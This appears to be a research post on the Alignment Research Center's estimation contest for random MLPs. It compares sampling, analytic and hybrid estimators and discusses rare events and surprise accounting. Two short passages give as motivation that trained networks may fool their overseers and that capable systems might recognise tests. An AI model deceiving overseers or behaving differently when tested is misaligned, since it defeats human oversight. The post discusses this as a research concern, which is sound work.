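It also fails when rare events matter. Suppose a network incurs a loss of one million on one input in ten million. This adds 0.1 to the average loss, but a sample of 10,000 random inputs will miss it 99.9% of the time, and the spread of the sampled losses won't show that it was missed. The hybrid above gets the right answer only if $h$ reproduces the event, since $a$ then includes the missing 0.1. If $h$ leaves out the part of the network that produces the event, the hybrid misses it just as plain Monte Carlo does, and its error bar is still narrow.

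The Alignment Research Center (ARC) cares most about this case. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes training a network on analytic estimates of its loss, so that it could learn to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in training. But an approximate analytic estimate can also miss such an event, as cumulant propagation did at the lowest probabilities in Wu and colleagues' test.

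### Do hybrids count as mechanistic?

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's personal view, gives the strictest account of "mechanistic". Its rule is never to assume that behaviour you haven't seen looks like behaviour you have, "for any object". This applies to the network, its individual neurons, and any complicated object derived from it, such as the difference $f - h$. Trusting the sample average of $f - h$ breaks the rule, so a control-variate hybrid isn't mechanistic by this standard, even if its analytic part supplies most of the estimate. Removing a neuron because it never fired in 1,024 pilot runs also breaks the rule.

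A mechanistic estimator can use randomness. The post gives the example of estimating the average of a function over the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, where the function is $+1$ if a number has an even number of prime factors and $-1$ if it has an odd number. A sampler and a mechanistic estimator can both check the same $m$ randomly chosen numbers and add up the results. The sampler then divides the total by $m$, while the mechanistic estimator divides it by $2^{30}$ because it starts from an estimate of zero and treats each check as information about that number only.

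The researcher also accepts samples of real-world data. Nobody can calculate from a network's weights how often users ask for help with homework, so it has to be measured. The justification is that training may have shaped the network to look good to its overseers, or even to fool them, while the process that generates the data has no such history unless someone has deliberately tampered with it.

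For example, suppose the input to a single ReLU is normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is zero. The average of the ReLU's output over $T$ observed inputs has variance $0.341/T$. An estimator that uses the inputs only to estimate their mean, and then applies the exact formula for the ReLU's expected output, has variance of about $0.25/T$. This second estimator is still mechanistic in the relevant sense, because it uses samples only to learn about the data and handles the network by calculation.

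### What ARC rewards

The contest's main prizes depend only on the score. ARC awards separate prizes, of \$10,000 in Phase 1 and \$20,000 in Phase 2, for the method that most improves its understanding of the problem.

ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* prioritise mechanistic methods. ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants, performance optimisation or opaque code written by language models. It makes an exception for clever sampling based on "interesting structural observations". The judges will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one where new mechanistic ideas improved performance the most. A hybrid estimator could presumably win for its analytic part.

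The preference for analytic estimators comes from their intended use on capable systems that might recognize any test. A random network can't do this, so there the preference only makes sense as a way to develop methods that might later work on trained networks. In its contest announcement, the Alignment Research Center also says that people should ultimately use whichever methods perform best.

### How much does a successful hybrid explain?

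jamesrahenry counts four teams in Phase 1 that gave up on the analytic calculation as an answer but kept it as a tool for sorting neurons or correcting samples. A natural measure of how much such a calculation captures is the share of the sampling variance that it removes. hyojun_kwon's control at layer 6 removes 58%, for instance. But this number can mislead in several ways.

The variance reduction from a control variate depends on the sampler, because evenly spread points leave less variance to remove. Variance reduction also ignores bias, since an estimator that always returns the same number has no variance, however wrong it is. The reduction in MSE is a better measure, but it shrinks as the sample grows. For a simple average of the analytic and sampling estimates, we can avoid this problem by measuring how many extra samples would give the same improvement as the analytic calculation.

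A control can also remove a large share of the variance because little of the network is left to explain. A perfectly centred control at the penultimate layer would remove 99% of the variance, but all the difficulty would then be in computing the centre. jamesrahenry quotes hyojun_kwon, who describes this as a bias problem presented as variance reduction.

Rare events add very little to the variance. An event that changes an output by 1 on one input in a million contributes $10^{-6}$, or 0.0025% of the typical variance of 0.04 at 32 layers. A hybrid could therefore explain 99.99% of the variance without accounting for the event at all.

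We may learn nothing about a particular network from a sampler's gain, even if the gain is real. The Kerdock directions, for example, are the same for every network. They work because scaling the input scales the output and because random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and both are true of the whole class of networks.

ARC uses two other measures. One is MSE at a given amount of compute, the standard in the contest. The other is surprise accounting, which adds up, in bits, how surprising the checks in an explanation are and how surprising the network's performance remains afterwards. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* works through the example of the 10-parameter network, where the total is about 40 bits. Nearly all of this comes from checking the signs and sizes of the weights and how closely certain coefficients agree. ARC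 considers a network fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

Nobody selects the weights of a random network, so that number is zero. A rough estimate with a well-calibrated margin of error would leave almost no surprise, and so would count as full understanding. By this measure, neither a hybrid nor a purely analytic estimator can demonstrate much understanding on random networks, however accurate it is.
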